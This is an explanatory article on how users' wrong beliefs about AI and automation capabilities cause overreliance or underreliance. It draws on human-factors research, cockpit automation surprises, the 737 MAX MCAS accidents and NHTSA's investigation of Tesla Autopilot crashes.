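# Mismatches Between User Expectations and Actual AI Capabilities as a Safety Hazard

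## What does it mean to misjudge an AI's abilities, and when is it dangerous?

People use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read scans, steer cars, write software and answer questions about law or health. In most of these uses, a person chooses which tasks to give the system and can check, correct or ignore its output. Those choices depend on what the person believes the system can do, and that belief may be wrong. People who overestimate a system let its mistakes through, while people who underestimate it discard good answers or do a worse job by hand on tasks it would have got right.

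Research on this problem predates chatbots and began with machines in cockpits, ships and factories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that many later studies of AI advice cite, treats too much trust and too little as the same kind of failure, in which a person's trust does not match what the machine can do. In one of its examples, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, operators at some paper mills refused to use automated controllers, which reduced the benefit the machines could have brought.

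### The basic terms

A *mental model* is a person's beliefs about what a system does, what it can do and when it fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the beliefs about failure. In its example, an AI system advises a doctor on whether to place patients in a costly outpatient program, recommending an action h(x) for each patient x. The system's *error boundary* is the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong, expressed as a function f(x, h(x)) that is true when the recommendation is correct and false when it is not. The doctor's mental model is, at its simplest, a second function m(x′) that is true for the patients on whom the doctor trusts the system. Its input is x′ rather than x because the doctor and the system may have different information. The doctor may know that a patient skips medication, which the health record omits, while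 the system may have more recent test results.

A mismatch occurs whenever f and m differ for a patient. *Overreliance* is when the doctor accepts a wrong recommendation, and *underreliance* is when the doctor rejects a correct one. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, case by case.

One mistaken belief can make a user trust an AI system too much in some cases and too little in others, so it makes little sense to ask which the user does overall. Suppose a system errs on older patients with high blood pressure and younger patients with low blood pressure, but a doctor believes it is bad with all older patients and only them. The doctor will overrule good advice about older patients with normal blood pressure and accept bad advice about younger patients with low blood pressure.

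In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called the two failures *misuse*, meaning overreliance on automation, and *disuse*, meaning neglect of it. They also described *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a task without regard for how this affects human performance, and so encourage both misuse and disuse. They found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that designers often create them by forgetting how rare the real problem is. If an alarm catches 99% of faults and goes off wrongly on 1% of healthy readings, and one reading in a thousand is a real fault, about ten of every eleven alarms are false. An operator who learns to ignore that alarm has a fairly accurate belief about it but will still miss the real fault.

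*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the automation does not flag. *Automation*, a NASA report by the psychologist Skitka, measured both tendencies. Eighty students ran simulated flights, and half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event, and these students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. On six others the aid recommended something that the other instruments contradicted, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, which they put at about 82% on average when it was actually 94%. Automation bias is therefore a pattern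 of behavior that people can show without overestimating the machine.

*Calibration* is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. When someone is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they hold with 80% confidence are correct. Lee and See applied the idea to trust in a machine, which can exceed the machine's capability (overtrust) or fall short of it (distrust). They also asked for *specificity*, meaning that people should place trust in particular functions at particular moments, as well as in the machine as a whole. Calibration alone is not enough, as a small calculation shows.

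### One hundred cases

Suppose an AI system and a person can each judge the same 100 cases, of which 80 are routine and 20 are unusual. The AI gets 72 of the routine cases right (90%) but only 8 of the unusual ones (40%). The person working alone gets 75% of each kind right, or 60 routine cases and 15 unusual ones.

A person who follows the AI on every case gets 80 correct answers, and a person who works alone gets 75. Following the AI on routine cases and handling the unusual ones alone gives 72 + 15, or 87. A person who does the reverse, following the AI only on the unusual cases, gets 60 + 8, or 68, which is fewer than they would get without the AI, even though they were selective about when to follow it.

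Now consider someone who believes that the system is right about 80% of the time, which is perfectly calibrated for the system as a whole. Because 80% is higher than 75%, they follow the AI everywhere and never get near 87%.

The two mistakes also differ in how much accuracy they lose. Keeping a routine case loses 0.15 of a correct answer on average (0.90 minus 0.75), while handing an unusual one to the AI loses 0.35. A person who cannot tell which kind of case they have should therefore keep it whenever the chance that it is unusual exceeds 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.35), or 30%.

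### How researchers measure reliance

When someone ends up with the same answer as an AI, they may have followed it, or they may have held that answer all along. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separated the two by having people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, and built two ratios from the rest:

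- **Relative AI reliance:** among the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** among the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

What is missing from 100% on the first ratio is underreliance, and what is missing on the second is overreliance.

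If the person's mistakes and the AI's are independent, then among the 100 cases the person is wrong and the AI right in 20 (18 routine, 2 unusual), and the person is right and the AI wrong in 15 (6 routine, 9 unusual). The final score is the 75 cases the person gets right alone, plus the cases where they switch to a right answer, minus the cases where they switch to a wrong one.

| How the person uses the AI | Correct answers | Switched to right advice | Held firm against wrong advice |
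|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it everywhere | 80 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 15 (0%) |
| Works alone | 75 | 0 of 20 (0%) | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| Follows it on routine cases only | 87 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Follows it on unusual cases only | 68 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |

A perfect score on only one of the ratios means little, because a person can get the first by always following the AI and the second by never following it. Perfect scores on both would give 95 correct answers, eight more than the person who knows the true boundary gets, because that person still accepts the AI's occasional mistakes on routine cases.

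Whether accepting those mistakes counts as overreliance depends on the definition. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, discusses a distinction proposed by Fok and Weld. Reliance can be judged by its outcome, which makes accepting any wrong answer inappropriate, or by the user's strategy, which makes accepting a wrong answer appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person on that kind of case. Judging by strategy is fairer to the user and emphasizes having a correct mental model of the AI, while judging by outcome is closer to what a patient or passenger experiences.

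Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, using reviews chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half. Participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation switched to right advice 29.59% of the time and held firm against wrong advice 71.87% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice to a high degree. But participants seem to have been reluctant to switch at all, since they gave in to wrong advice 28.13% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. Their accuracy barely changed, from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after.

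Other set-ups produce the opposite tendency. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants overrode wrong advice only about 40% of the time. In both cases, the underlying weakness is that people often fail to tell correct AI advice from wrong, which Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) also see in the wider literature.

These figures have limits. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measure appropriate reliance. Twenty recruited lay people or crowd workers, often for tasks outside their expertise, and seven of the 22 used a simulated AI. Results are hard to compare because only ten studies used the two ratios, while another ten scored final decisions without measuring whether the advice had changed anyone's mind.

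The ratios fit chatbots poorly too. A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text to produce answers in ordinary language. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a conversation with an LLM has no single moment when advice is given, that an answer can be partly right, and that a question about one's career or marriage may have no correct answer to score against. They propose tracking how much of the output users keep, whether users open the sources, and whether users reach their goal.

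### From a wrong belief to harm

Between a wrong belief and an injury there are several steps. Take a programmer who accepts AI-written code that contains a security flaw, an example from Ibrahim and colleagues, and fill in the details:

1. The programmer believes that the system writes safe code.
2. On the strength of that belief, the programmer gives it the login page to write.
3. The code looks tidy, and the programmer decides that a line-by-line review is not worth an afternoon.
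4. The flaw goes into the finished product with nobody aware of it.
5. An attacker finds it and steals the customers' data.

Roughly, the expected harm per task is the share of tasks delegated, times the AI's error rate on those tasks, times the share of errors that nobody catches, times the harm from each uncaught error. The programmer's belief about the AI's abilities affects the share of tasks they delegate and the share of errors that go uncaught. It can also affect the error rate by changing which tasks they delegate.

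How people use a machine depends on more than their beliefs about its abilities. Lee and See described trust as part of a sequence that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behavior, and noted that time pressure or the effort of using a machine can keep people from doing what they intend. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists three causes of misuse and disuse, only one of which is misjudging how useful the automation is. Another is failing to notice that there is a choice to make. So a programmer with an accurate view of an AI system may still skip reviewing its code when facing a deadline, and one who overestimates the system may still catch its mistakes out of a habit of reviewing everything.

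Users have less room to misjudge an AI's accuracy when its mistakes do more harm. Bansal and colleagues designed a game in which players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and lost nothing for declining. Under those rules, accepting is profitable on average only if the AI is right more than 80% of the time. A player who believes that a 75% accurate system is 85% accurate will accept its recommendations and lose an average of one cent per round. If a wrong answer cost only 4 cents, the same misjudgment would do no damage. Real stakes can be far higher. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which incorrect computer advice raised prescribing errors by 86.6%, and the errors that participants missed included potentially lethal ones.

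Errors are also more dangerous when they are hard to see. Pilots have long reported *automation surprises*, in which an automated system does something its operator did not expect. The surprise at least alerts the operator that something needs attention, whereas a fluent wrong answer does not. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable diagnostic system may be given a case unlike its training data and predict a low cancer risk with its usual confidence, while a busy clinician stops considering alternatives. Past success is a poor guide to how a system will do on a new task, because AI ability has a *jagged frontier*, meaning that a system can fail at tasks that look easier than ones it does well. Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to become harder to detect as AI improves, because the mistakes of more capable systems look more convincing.

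A second check can stop an error that the first person missed, but only if someone carries it out. Designers and regulators often assign this check to the human user. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limitations and remain aware of automation bias. This safeguard fails if the overseer relies on the machine instead of checking it. The students in Skitka's study had accurate gauges on the same screen as the faulty advice, but mostly followed the advice.

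It is uncertain how often misjudging an AI's abilities leads to harm. Ibrahim and colleagues had three LLMs sort 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found that the number of incidents involving overreliance has grown as AI use has spread. The database holds only what people report, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm per use.

Simply distrusting the machine isn't safe either. In the prescribing experiment, correct advice cut errors by 58.8%, and a doctor who ignores every alert loses that benefit. Skitka's students showed automation bias, but those with the aid still handled 88.67 of 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for those without it, even though the aid failed on twelve of the events.

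## What did pilots' surprises with cockpit automation show?

Airline pilots train on their aircraft's automation, pass tests on it and use it on almost every flight, yet it still surprises them. Researchers have surveyed pilots about these surprises and staged them in simulators, producing detailed evidence of how a skilled user's mental model of a machine goes wrong.

Much of the research on these surprises concerns the flight management system, a computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route. The system works in *modes*, each with its own rule for controlling the aircraft. In one mode, the autopilot climbs at a rate the pilot has set. In another, it holds a chosen airspeed and climbs at whatever rate that speed allows. The system can also change modes without a command, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or is about to fly too slowly.

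### How automation surprises arise

The automation surprises that Sarter, Woods and Billings described include failures to act as well as unexpected actions. Woods and Sarter (1998) explain in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that the crew's beliefs about what the automation is set up to do, is doing and will do next come to differ from reality. This can start with a pilot's slip or an automatic change of mode. Crews seldom notice the mismatch from their displays before the aircraft itself behaves oddly, such as by flying past the point where it should have begun to descend, and by then they may have little time to recover.

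*Mode confusion* is one common source of surprise. The operator is mistaken about which mode the system is in, so their next action has an effect they did not intend. Woods and Sarter found the risk of surprise greatest when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the operator's mental model has gaps, and the displays give weak feedback.

All of these were present in a 1990 crash at Bangalore, which Sarter and Woods (1993) describe in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier. This switched the autopilot, probably without the pilot realizing it, into a mode called "open descent," which set the engines to idle and ignored any programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact.

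### What pilots knew about their own automation

Sarter and Woods ran three studies of pilots and the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300. First they sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% that it had modes and features they did not understand. Next, Sarter watched ten crews retraining for the aircraft. The crews learned the standard procedures quickly, but even in the last sessions many struggled with unusual situations. For example, a pilot might be able to describe what the automatic throttle did in a normal takeoff but not apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

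The third study tested for these problems by having 20 airline pilots each fly a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience flying this kind of aircraft for an airline, and six were finishing their training. During the flight, the researchers set tasks, introduced a fault and asked the pilots what the system would do next. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more than 14 fell short on each of seven other tasks.

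One of those tasks was to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. Sixteen pilots described a procedure that left the automatic throttle on. Below 64 knots, that throttle would have moved the engines back toward takeoff power after the pilot pulled the levers back. Only four pilots disconnected it without prompting, and one of them believed this was standard procedure but did not know the reason for it.

Another task was to leave the automatic approach mode late in the descent, as a pilot might have to do to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three ways of doing this, and seven knew none. When the researchers cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, some pilots took several minutes to notice. The display indicated the fault only by removing symbols.

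One participant remarked afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspected that many pilots were unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. Pilots can get through most flights with a few familiar modes, and the situations that would expose a gap are rare. The evidence that pilots were unaware is indirect, because it comes from comparing one group's survey answers with another group's performance, and many of the surveyed pilots did admit to gaps. But a pilot who knows that some features are unclear may still not realize that the throttle's behavior at 40 knots is one of them.

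In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe analyzed 178 questionnaires that asked airline pilots to explain surprising events in which the automation had worked as designed. When an autopilot overshot the turn onto its landing course, 83% of pilots gave explanations that were all acceptable. That fell to 49% for an autopilot that climbed past its assigned altitude, and to 21% for one that missed the altitude limits on a programmed descent. Neither flight hours nor experience with automation predicted how well pilots explained the events.

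Mauro and colleagues attribute the differences to how much pilots can infer from their own flying. A person steering by hand would overshoot a sharp turn for the same reasons as the autopilot, but the programmed descent depends on calculations the pilot never sees. Some of the failures may have occurred simply because the questionnaire included events that might not apply to the aircraft a pilot was currently flying.

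Pilots who understand two autopilot modes may still not notice which one is active. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) had 12 airline pilots fly simulated landings by commanding an angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter secretly switched the autopilot to a mode that controls the rate of descent, and the aircraft sank too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect this before the aircraft was well off its path. Sarter and Woods had pointed to an airliner on which pilots entered both values through the same display, where an angle of 2.5 degrees looked almost the same as a rate of 2,500 feet per minute.

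### Searching a design for surprises

If a design makes certain surprises likely, its designers could look for them before anyone flies the aircraft. The computer scientist John Rushby showed how in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002), using an event from a NASA simulator study.

A crew flying level at 2,100 feet received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain dialed in 5,000, which armed *altitude capture*, the function that stops a climb at the chosen height. Shortly after the plane passed 4,000 feet, it was close enough to the target for the autopilot to begin leveling off. The autopilot switched to capture mode, which disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the vertical speed wheel, which took the autopilot out of capture mode and left nothing to stop the climb at 5,000 feet. The captain noticed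 at 5,000 feet, said "Oops, it didn't arm," and leveled off at about 5,500.

Rushby's method for finding such cases has five steps:

1. **Describe the machine as a set of states.** Two variables are enough here. One is the autopilot's mode (vertical speed, airspeed, altitude capture or altitude hold), and the other is whether the capture function is armed.
2. **List the events that change the state.** The pilot can select three of the modes or press the capture button, and the aircraft can near its target altitude or reach it. Each event has a rule. For example, if the aircraft nears the target with capture armed, the autopilot enters capture mode and disarms the function.
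3. **Describe the pilot's mental model in the same way.** Rushby's imagined pilot keeps track of one thing, which is whether the aircraft will stop at the target. Pressing the capture button turns this belief on or off, and reaching the target turns it off. Nothing else affects it.
4. **Define agreement.** The aircraft will stop at the target if capture is armed or if the autopilot is in capture mode. The pilot should believe that it will stop in exactly those cases.
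5. **Have a program try the events in every possible order.** It continues until it finds a disagreement or has covered every state that the system can reach. This kind of exhaustive search is called *model checking*.

The program found a disagreement in 0.24 seconds, and it was the one that had caught the captain:

| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed? | Will the climb stop? | Does the pilot think so? |
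|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears target | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

The researchers Leveson and Palmer had already found this problem by examining the design by hand. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its target altitude. The aircraft would then level off at that altitude even if the pilot used the vertical speed wheel to change how it climbs.

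When Rushby added this repair and ran the search again, the program found a new disagreement. Selecting altitude hold now disarmed capture, while the pilot still believed it was armed. He changed the rule so that altitude hold only suspended capture. The next search found a third problem. A pilot could cancel capture by pressing its button again early in the climb, but not once the aircraft had begun to level off. Rushby made the button do nothing during that phase, and with all three changes in place the program found no disagreement in any of the seven states it could reach.

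He also tested a forgetful pilot by adding an event that can reverse the pilot's belief at any moment. A light showing whether capture is armed solved the problem, but only if the pilot checked it before each action.

Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot, and the mental model he gave the pilot was only a plausible guess. His method also misses surprises caused by overloaded attention. But the example shows that a sensible repair, proposed by people who had studied the design closely, can create a new surprise. The captain's belief was also reasonable, but it was briefly wrong during the climb.

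### The function that pilots had not heard of

Rushby's imagined pilot was missing one detail of a familiar function, whereas the pilots of a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in 2018 did not know their aircraft had the function that was pushing its nose down.

That function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that Boeing designed it to make the MAX handle like the previous generation of the 737. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, part of the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, this was allowed because analysis had classed the function as not hazardous.

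Pilots had reason to expect that they could stop an unwanted movement of the stabilizer by pulling against it. If the autopilot wrongly drove the nose down, pulling back on the control column triggered a switch that cut off the electric motor moving the stabilizer. MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back, so it disabled that switch. Barshi and colleagues point out that a crew might have no way of telling whether the autopilot or MCAS was moving the stabilizer, and therefore whether pulling back would stop it.

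On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, one sensor gave false readings. A stall warning began shaking the captain's controls as the aircraft left the runway, and alerts showed that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings did not match. The crew retracted the flaps, which armed MCAS. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain kept correcting this with a thumb switch without mentioning it to the first officer. After MCAS had activated 21 times, the captain handed the controls to the first officer, who did not correct enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

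Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed the following March. The two accidents killed all 346 people on board, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *'A Gap'*. Barshi and colleagues write that the Ethiopian crew "supposedly knew about MCAS" and had refreshed their training on how to disable it, so ignorance of the function cannot explain both crashes. Even on the Lion Air flight, the confusion started before MCAS activated.

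Boeing and its US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also misjudged the pilots. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the crews did not react as both had assumed, partly because they faced several alarms at once. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, those assumptions were part of the hazard assessments for the flight controls.

The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, after changes to the aircraft and pilot training. The new software limits MCAS to one nose-down command (Aviation Today, 2020), and the aircraft must have an alert for disagreeing sensors, previously an optional purchase. The FAA concluded that the changes also addressed the reliance on a single sensor, according to a Senate Commerce Committee document that quotes its conclusions. Airlines had to train pilots on MCAS, including simulator practice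 with its failures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020). Because these changes were made together, the MAX's later record cannot show how much the training alone contributed.

### Overtrusting pilots or confusing systems?

Explanations of automation surprise differ in how much they attribute to the individual pilot. Parasuraman and Manzey proposed that people come to trust automation too much, stop checking it closely and lose track of what it is doing. Rankin, Woltjer and Field instead described crews as constantly fitting what they see into their understanding of the situation, until something does not fit and they have to revise that understanding. In this account, surprises come from how pilots, displays and complex automation work together.

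De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, compared the two accounts using a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, 180 of whom described their most recent surprise. They reasoned that if overtrust were the cause, pilots would trust the automation much less afterward and would often need an alarm or a colleague to alert them to the problem. But trust did not change for 59% of the pilots, and only 9% reported a large drop. In 89% of cases, the pilots said they had noticed the problem themselves. De Boer and Dekker concluded that the data fitted the second account.

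The survey is weaker evidence than this suggests. Pilots had to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", which favors events they noticed themselves. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that pilots may also have remembered events in a way that made themselves look better.

The answers about causes are even harder to interpret. Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63% of the events. Because aircraft systems rarely break, De Boer and Dekker think most of these pilots misunderstood automation that was working properly. That is plausible, but the survey did not check it. Pilots cited overtrust or complacency in 38 of the 180 events, or 21%. De Boer and Dekker report this as only 12%, which is its share of all 315 causes that pilots named, and compare it with 19% for lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems. If the 19% is a share of events, the two causes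 were about equally common.

Most surprises do no harm. De Boer and Hurts report in *Automation surprise* that pilots in the survey experienced about three a year. Of the events that De Boer and Dekker analyzed, 90% did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one led to damage.

The two accounts point to different remedies. If the problem is overtrust, pilots need training to keep checking the automation. If the problem is how crews and systems work together, pilots need practice with ambiguous and conflicting information, and the automation may need to change. More vigilance would not have helped the captain in Rushby's example much, because he was actively operating the autopilot and had a reasonable belief about it.

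Woods and Sarter recommended fewer modes, simpler automatic changes between them, and displays that show what the automation will do next. They wanted these displays to work like the moving map, which lets pilots see the route ahead at a glance. They also wanted more training, but airlines told them there was time to teach only a basic set of modes and that pilots learned the rest on the job. Mauro and colleagues suggest teaching what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it does when it reaches or misses that target.

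### What carries over to AI without fixed modes

Rushby could search every possibility because the autopilot he analyzed had a short list of modes and fixed rules for moving between them. An LLM has no such list, and its developers cannot write a set of rules for when it will be wrong. It may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when the user rephrases it. There is therefore no complete description of the LLM to compare with the user's mental model. This also limits what user training can do, because a mistaken belief about which legal questions a chatbot will get right may have no definite correction, unlike a pilot's mistaken belief about the throttle at 40 knots.

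The software around an LLM is more like an autopilot. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, may or may not have permission to send email, delete files or spend money, and may or may not ask before acting. Designers can list these settings and check them against what users would naturally assume. If a user withdraws an agent's permission to send email while it is working, the user will probably expect messages already in the queue to stay there. If the agent sends them anyway, the user faces the same kind of problem as a pilot whose cancel button stops working partway through a climb. A search like Rushby's could find this problem before release.

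The pilot studies also give reason to doubt that everyday use teaches people where an AI system fails. The pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator handled routine tasks well and made most of their mistakes in rare situations that the researchers set up. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for the same few tasks may likewise learn little about how it handles others. An agent that shows its next step before taking it would give the user some of the advance notice that Woods and Sarter wanted for pilots, but the user would still have to judge whether that step is right.

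## What happened when drivers expected too much of their cars?

Car drivers also supervise automation, but with much less preparation than pilots. Someone who buys a car that can steer and brake by itself can use the system on the drive home, without taking a course or passing a test. These systems are usually *partial driving automation*, or Level 2 on the scale that engineers use. The car controls both its speed and its position in the lane, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. From Level 3 up, the car drives itself in at least some conditions, and the driver does not have to watch continuously. A driver who mistakes a Level 2 system for a Level 3 one may stop watching a road that the car cannot handle alone.

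### One system with two names

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, tested how much the description of a system affects what drivers expect of it. They recruited 90 drivers who had never used Level 2 automation and had them all drive the same car, a Cadillac with its logos covered. Half of the drivers received training that called the system "AutonoDrive" and stressed what it could do and how much work it saved. The other half received training that called it "DriveAssist" and stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Within each half, a third read a booklet, a third watched a video and a third saw a demonstration on the road.

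Both versions contained the same safety information and no false statements. The AutonoDrive booklet had a photo of a smiling driver with both hands behind their head, while the DriveAssist booklet showed a driver with their hands near the wheel. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded mostly energetic but read the limitations quickly and flatly.

After this training, 88 of the 90 drivers knew they had to keep watching the road, but they were less accurate about what the car could do. The questionnaire described eight possible collisions, such as one with a deer walking toward the lane. In all eight cases, the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid the collision by itself. Singer and Jenness thought the system was unlikely to do enough in most of these cases.

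The drivers then used the system for about 31 miles on a highway and answered many of the same questions again.

| | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about whether the system responds to vehicles beside the car (after driving) | 56% | 16% |
| Wrong about whether it responds to vehicles behind the car (after driving) | 31% | 11% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 88% | 77% |
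| Time with feet away from the pedals | 70% | 54% |
| Took more than five seconds to take back control | 23% | 6% |

The Cadillac's system allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel, so the hand and foot figures measure confidence rather than rule-breaking. The last row comes from a point on the route where the system returned control without advance notice. In a fact sheet, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), which sponsored the study, attributes the slow responses to the training materials. But the two groups did not differ significantly by the four-second cutoff that Singer and Jenness had chosen in advance. A researcher in the passenger seat also told slow drivers to take the wheel, and some may have been waiting for that instruction.

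Driving the car did not correct the mistakes. After the drive, the groups differed on only three of the eight collision questions, because the DriveAssist drivers had become more confident. The share of them who wrongly thought the system would slow down if they took a tight curve too fast rose from 27% to 62%. They had driven in daylight, in dry conditions and light traffic, and most had seen nothing that tested this belief. Singer and Jenness suggest that a generally good impression of the system may have raised the drivers' expectations of everything it did.

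The experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from the name, because the photos, wording and tone also changed. Among the AutonoDrive drivers, 42% thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist drivers. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence people even when they recognize it as misleading. The group averages do not show whether the drivers who found the name misleading were overconfident themselves, as this explanation would require.

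### What drivers expect from a name

Many untrained people make the bigger mistake of thinking that a Level 2 car can drive itself. *What's In A Name?* (2018), a survey by the American motoring association AAA, found that 40% of respondents expected this of systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist. Many of Singer and Jenness's participants also seemed to arrive with this belief, but the short training session corrected it in almost all of them.

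AAA asked about several names together, so its survey cannot show whether one misleads people more than another. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, compared them in a survey that Singer and Jenness cite as Teoh (2020). People were more likely to think they could safely do something other than drive when the system was called Autopilot than when it had the name of a competing Level 2 system. Nees (2018) also found that consumers associated the name Autopilot with higher levels of automation. Both studies measured opinions about names, so they do not establish how people behave once they own the car.

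### What US investigators found in 956 crashes

Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer on.

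The investigation grew to cover 956 crashes up to August 2023, according to *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA's closing summary. The agency set aside 489 of them, for example because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or there was too little data. It sorted the other 467 into three groups. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road. In the remaining 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer.

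All 13 fatal crashes among the 467 were in the first group. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that for 109 of that group's crashes, investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19. A car at 70 miles per hour travels more than 500 feet in five seconds. Investigators could reconstruct the driver's response in 135 crashes. The driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of these, and steered that late or not at all in 78%.

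These drivers had passed Autopilot's attention check, which required them to move the steering wheel occasionally, something a person can do without looking up. Tesla's Autosteer also resisted when a driver adjusted the steering and then switched off, while the other Level 2 systems NHTSA tested allowed the adjustment and then resumed lane centering. NHTSA thought Autosteer's response could discourage drivers from helping to steer. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a permissive system with weak checks on the driver.

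NHTSA concluded that this combination had produced "a critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It added that the name could lead drivers to think the system is more capable than it is, and that competitors mostly used words such as "assist" or "team."

### Mistaken belief or inattention?

NHTSA's evidence about individual crashes came from videos, data logs and crash reports. These can show that a driver failed to brake for a fire truck, but not whether the driver expected the car to brake. Someone who knew that the car might not stop, but was reading a text message, would leave the same record. Each of the three groups has at least two possible explanations:

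| Type of crash | Number | A mistaken belief that would explain it | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits something ahead | 211 | The car will brake for anything in its path | The driver knew the risk but was distracted |
| Car loses its grip | 145 | Autopilot can cope with slippery roads | The driver misjudged the road, as can happen in any car |
| Car drifts off after the driver overrides Autosteer | 111 | Autosteer is still on | The driver was distracted and did not notice the drift |

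The third group most resembles the mode confusion that pilots experience. Turning the wheel far enough switched off Autosteer but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody was steering. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. Drivers' mistaken beliefs about the mode probably contributed, although NHTSA also blamed inattention.

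Expecting too much of a car can also cause inattention. A driver who expects the car to brake has less reason to look up and may pick up a phone as a result, while other drivers would pick one up in any car. The log would show a distracted driver in either case, but correcting the belief might have prevented the first driver's crash.

Establishing whether the automation was in control can take an investigation. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* covers a crash in which a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. NHTSA excluded 81 of its 956 crashes because Autopilot was not fully engaged or the crash was unrelated to the investigation.

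Crash files also leave out drivers who didn't crash. To estimate how much overconfidence raises the risk of a crash, researchers would need to know how many drivers overestimate Autopilot without crashing, and how often drivers with accurate beliefs crash.

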